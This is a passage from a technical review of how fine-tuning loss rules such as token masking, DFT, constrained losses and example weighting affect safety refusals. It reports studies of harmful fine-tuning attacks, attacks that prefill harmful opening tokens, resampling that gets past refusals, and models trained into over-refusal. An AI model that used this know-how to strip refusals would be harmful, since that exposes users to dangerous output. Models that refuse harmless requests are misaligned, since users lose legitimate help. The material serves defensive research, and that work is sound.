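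If damping gave a lower ASR than the best plain SFT run at equal task performance, and the random mask did not, that would be good evidence that improbable tokens contribute to safety erosion. If a low learning rate did equally well, damping would offer little benefit beyond that of smaller steps. A developer would still want to compare damping with the simplest repair, since ten refusal examples reduced ASR to 0% in the experiments of Guo and colleagues. They checked general benchmarks after the repair, but those benchmarks don't measure whether the model had also started refusing harmless requests.

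## Harmful examples and the teaching of new refusals

Fine-tuning data may pair harmful requests with answers that comply, by accident or by design. It may also include refusals that a developer added because the model answers requests it should decline. In both cases, the change in behaviour depends on an improbable token at the start of the response. Damping the update from that token tends to preserve the model's current behaviour, which helps protect existing refusals from harmful examples but makes new refusals harder to teach.

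### What damping does to a harmful example

Suppose a model would open its reply to a harmful request with "I", the start of a refusal, with probability 0.99. The training example opens with "Sure", which has a probability of 0.01. No published experiment seems to have tested masking, clipping or DFT on harmful examples, so the effects described here follow from the formulas alone. These are the weights on the loss for "Sure" as its probability rises:

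| Rule | p = 0.01 | p = 0.10 | p = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| STM (mask fixed before training) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mask recomputed at each step, threshold 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| DFT | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| EAFT | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.23 |

Clipping slows the change to "Sure" but does not prevent it. The token receives its full update at first, receives none once its probability has risen slightly, and receives the full update again at the next refresh.

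DFT cuts the first update a hundredfold, but it only halves the update once p reaches 0.5. With plain gradient descent and "I" as the only rival, "Sure" would take about 19 times as long to rise from 0.01 to 0.5 as it would under SFT. Nearly nine tenths of that time would be spent getting to 0.1, and the refusal would weaken quickly after that. Any rule that recomputes its weights from the current probability has this weakness. Adam could also shorten the delay by enlarging the damped steps.

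With a fixed mask, the model never trains on "Sure" in that example, but it may still stop refusing. Harmless examples that open with "Sure" can raise the word's probability through the shared weights, and the later tokens of the harmful answer may be probable enough that the mask does not exclude them. Repeated requests can also get past a refusal long before p reaches 0.5. At p = 0.1, ten independent replies have a 65% chance of including at least one that opens with "Sure".

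### Shallow safety alignment

The later tokens of a harmful answer can be fairly probable because safety training mostly changes how replies begin. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow safety alignment. On the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, Llama 2 7B Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Its predictions on harmful answers differed from its base model's much more at the first few tokens than later on.

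Changing only the opening of a reply had a large effect. The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. That rate fell to 16.4% when the researchers started its replies with "I cannot", and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". Starting the chat model's replies with the first five tokens of a harmful answer raised its attack success rate from near zero to 42.1%.

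Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on 100 harmful examples. The loss and the gradient norm were much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones, as expected for improbable targets, because the gradient of the softmax loss grows as the target's probability falls. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps and 87.9% after six.

The researchers also found large gradients at the opening of harmless examples. The chat model assigned high probability to openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the examples went straight to the answer. On two harmless datasets, the attack success rate reached 13.6% and 22.1% within ten steps, close to its level after more than 600 steps. The researchers suggest that the large updates to these openings also disrupt refusals. This is the most direct support for the idea that training on improbable tokens erodes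 refusals during harmless fine-tuning, but early update steps that were too large could also explain the timing.

### Limiting change at the first five tokens

To protect the opening, Qi and colleagues replace cross-entropy with

L = −Σ (2/βₜ) log σ(βₜ log(pₜ/qₜ))

where q is the original model's probability for the target token, σ(x) is 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and βₜ sets the strength of the limit at position t. They use 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. The gradient is the SFT gradient multiplied by

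w = 2 / (1 + (p/q)^β)

The weight starts at 1 and falls as the token becomes more probable than it was originally, whereas DFT's weight rises. For a token that starts at 0.01:

| Rule | p = 0.01 | p = 0.10 | p = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFT | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Constrained loss, first token | 1 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Constrained loss, tokens 2 to 5 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.0008 |
| Constrained loss, later tokens | 1 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

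The constrained loss depends on a token's probability as well as its position. A token that starts at a probability of 0.95 has so little room to rise that its weight stays above 0.94 even when β is 2. The loss therefore works much like PSFT with a permanent reference copy, except that it limits updates gradually and is much stricter near the start of the response.

Because the first update is undamped, the researchers also raise the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. They tested this warm-up separately, along with versions of the loss that use the same β at every position. These are the results for Llama 2 7B Chat after training on 100 harmful examples, on harmless dialogue summaries, and on GSM8K:

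| Training | ASR, harmful examples (%) | ASR, summaries (%) | Summary score (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 88.9 | 23.4 | 51.7 | 41.7 |
| Plain SFT with warm-up | 89.4 | 3.8 | 51.9 | 41.6 |
| Constrained loss without warm-up | 29.1 | 23.1 | 50.2 | 37.2 |
| Constrained loss with warm-up | 4.6 | 3.2 | 50.1 | 37.4 |
| β = 0.1 at every position | 86.2 | 3.9 | 51.7 | 39.4 |
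| β = 0.5 at every position | 7.2 | 3.5 | 49.8 | 34.8 |
| β = 2 at every position | 0.5 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 2.1 |

On harmful examples, the constrained loss produced most of the reduction in attack success rate (ASR), and warm-up alone had no effect. On the harmless summaries, however, warm-up alone reduced ASR from 23.4% to 3.8%, while the constrained loss without warm-up left it at 23.1%. Smaller early steps were therefore enough to preserve refusals on this dataset.

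The results also favour a limit that varies with token position. A strict limit on every token kept ASR at 0.5% but almost prevented the model from learning arithmetic. Concentrating the limit on the opening tokens lowered the GSM8K score by about 4 points. With Gemma 1.1 7B, it did not lower the GSM8K score, and ASR after training on harmful examples was 1.9%, compared with 81.6% for plain SFT.

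A rule based only on probability would damp a new product name in the middle of an answer as strongly as an equally improbable "Sure" at the start. The positional limit lets the model learn the product name, but it also damps harmless new openings and barely damps harmful content later in the response.

### Finding harmful tokens at any position

*Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested masking the first five tokens of every response. Compared with plain SFT, this made the model safer on HEx-PHI but worse on a test of general tasks, because the opening tokens also carried information about the task. Some later tokens had also moved the model towards unsafe behaviour. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also argues that fixed positions are unreliable when harmful material sits inside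 an otherwise harmless example.

Both groups compare two reference models instead. Li, Liu and colleagues train one on harmful answers and the other on good examples of the task, and give each token the score

score = log P_harmful − log P_task

They then mask a fixed share of tokens, choosing those with the highest scores, and report better safety and task performance than methods that remove whole examples.

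An and colleagues compare an aligned model with a copy whose safety training they have deliberately broken. When the regularisation constant in their loss is small, the weight on a token is approximately

w = min(1, 2a/(a + b))

where a is its probability under the aligned model and b its probability under the broken one. If "Sure" has a probability of 0.01 under the aligned model and 0.90 under the broken one, its weight is 0.02. If "That" has a probability of 0.02 under both, its weight is 1. The comparison therefore separates a harmful opening from unfamiliar wording, which the model's own probability cannot do. They report that the method preserved safety on both separate and hidden harmful examples, but it requires a developer to build and run an unsafe model.

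Wang, Shi and colleagues choose tokens by identity, penalizing changes to the probabilities of 50 tokens associated with refusals. They report an attack success rate (ASR) of 13.5 to 29.5% on HarmBench across training sets with up to 10% harmful examples. Because of shallow alignment, the original model gives refusal tokens less probability after the start of a harmful answer, which makes it a poor reference. To correct for this, their method mixes in predictions the original model makes without the request as input.

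### Weighting whole examples

In March 2026, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, proposed a rule that weights entire examples. For each example it computes

s = log[π(y | x) / π(refusal | x)]

where x is the request, y is the training answer, and the refusal is a generic one such as "I cannot fulfill your request." The weight is each example's share of the batch:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ)

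The program recomputes the weights at every step, with τ = 1 in the experiments.

The answer "That would be Paris." has a probability of about 0.01. If a refusal of that question has a probability of one in a million, the score is 9.2. If a harmful answer has a probability of one in a million and a refusal has a probability of 0.5, the score is −13.1, so the harmful answer gets about one five-billionth of the weight of the answer about Paris.

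The update from every token in the harmful answer shrinks by the same factor, including the probable tokens that DFT would keep. The answer about Paris keeps its weight despite the improbable "That", because the model would be even less likely to refuse the question. Within each example, though, improbable tokens keep their usual share of the update, so the weights don't protect general skills from unfamiliar wording. As written, the formula can also give harmless examples very different weights. If two answers' scores differ by 5, one gets 148 times the weight of the other, so a few examples could dominate a batch.

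*Antibody* combines this rule with a special stage of safety training beforehand. That stage makes the gradients from harmful examples small, and a further loss term trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated harmful update. The researchers added the parts one at a time and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 examples, of which 80% came from GSM8K and 20% were harmful:

| Training | Harmful replies (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
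|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 23.94 | 10.90 |
| With smaller harmful gradients | 13.02 | 16.00 |
| With example weights as well | 4.44 | 13.83 |
| With the refusal term as well | 1.24 | 15.07 |

The weights cut harmful replies by about two thirds and lowered accuracy by 2 points. The ablation did not include the weights on a model with ordinary safety training, so it is unclear how well they would work alone. Across four datasets, the full method reduced the average rate of harmful replies from 33.6% to 7.0%, but the rate was still 24.2% after training on general instructions. Protection also weakened at a learning rate of 1e-4, ten times the default, possibly because the model drifted enough to give harmful answers larger weights.

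Goel and colleagues' adaptive penalty is coarser still, because it works on whole batches. They report that it reduced the attack success rate in harmful fine-tuning from about 97% to between 1% and 9%.

*Antibody*'s score would also be low for a harmless request that the model currently refuses. That could be useful, because Wang, Hu and colleagues found in October 2026 that training a model to answer such requests can weaken its other refusals.

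### Teaching a model to refuse

Now suppose the model complies with a type of request that the developer wants it to decline. The training response is "I cannot help with that." and the probabilities are invented:

| | I | cannot | help | with | that | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability (p) | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Pull under plain SFT | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
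| Pull under STM | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Pull under DFT | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The token "I" supplies 45% of the total pull under plain SFT, less than 2% under DFT and none under STM. Under DFT and STM, the model would therefore mostly be trained to finish refusals, which even base models do fairly well once a refusal has begun. *Antibody*'s weights would cause a similar problem, because a generic refusal used as the training answer scores close to zero, far below the 9.2 of the answer about Paris.

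These are again predictions from the formulas, but both theory and experiments indicate that the early tokens matter most. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) splits the SFT gradient for refusals into contributions from early and late tokens and proves an upper bound on the late tokens' contribution. The bound assumes that the base model already continues such text consistently.

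Some safety training depends on improbable refusals. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on examples in which a refusal abruptly follows up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. This training cut the attack success rate from 42.1% to 2.8% when an attacker supplied five harmful tokens, while the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The researchers describe the examples as incoherent text that people would be unlikely to write. The first refusal token should therefore be very improbable, and STM would mask it.

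A model can learn to be safe without a stock opening such as "I cannot". *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on only the reasons for refusing, which reduced needless refusals and rarely compromised safety. Masking "I cannot" would not have the same effect. The responses in that experiment start with the reason, so the model learns to open with it. With masking, the model learns to give the reason only after "I cannot", and it is not trained to start a refusal.

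### Exempting refusals from damping

A simple solution is to damp the task examples and train on the refusals with ordinary cross-entropy:

L = α × (loss on refusals) + (1 − α) × (damped loss on task examples)

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes this kind of split without the damping, and notes that a larger α favours safety but may cost usefulness.

Adding damping changes the balance between the two terms. Take a batch with one copy of the refusal in the table and 19 task responses, each with 76 tokens at 0.95 and 24 at 0.05. If both terms count equally and the loss sums over all tokens, the refusal's "I" supplies these shares of the total pull:

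| Training | Share of the pull from "I" |
|---|---|
| Plain SFT on everything | 0.2% |
| DFT on everything | 0.01% |
| DFT on task examples, plain SFT on the refusal | 1.1% |

The exemption makes the refusal more than five times as influential as it was under plain SFT. Multiplying the refusal loss by about 0.18 would restore the original balance.

Refusal examples can have too much influence, because plain SFT teaches refusals very quickly. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) trained five models on refusals alone. Refusal of harmful requests levelled off within a few steps, but three of the models refused more than 80% of harmless requests by step 10, and the other two did by step 30. Mixing in helpful answers reduced refusal of harmless requests. Models trained on the selected mixtures refused about 90 to 93% of harmful requests and 14 to 23% of harmless ones.

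*Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites earlier work in which a training mix with only about 5% refusals often produced safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) uses constraints that require a high probability of refusal on each unsafe prompt and a low one on each safe prompt. The constraints did not generalise from the first safety dataset, so the researchers switched to a larger one.

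Training on refusals without damping can also damage general skills. In *HARC* (2026), plain SFT on the safety data lowered IFEval scores from 0.69 to between 0.46 and 0.58. Rewriting the safety examples in wording closer to the model's own may avoid some of this damage. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, such rewriting largely preserved reasoning. On one dataset, harmful replies were also rarer after training on the rewritten examples, at 4.8% compared with 17.1%. Rewriting can make most of a response more probable, but if the model currently complies, the token that begins the refusal will still be improbable and will need an exemption from damping.

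The developer also has to decide which examples to exempt from damping. It would be safer to exempt only examples from a set the developer has checked. Exempting particular words would be too broad, since refusals share ordinary words such as "I" with other answers. Exempting any response that looks like a refusal would let a customer's data teach needless refusals at full strength.
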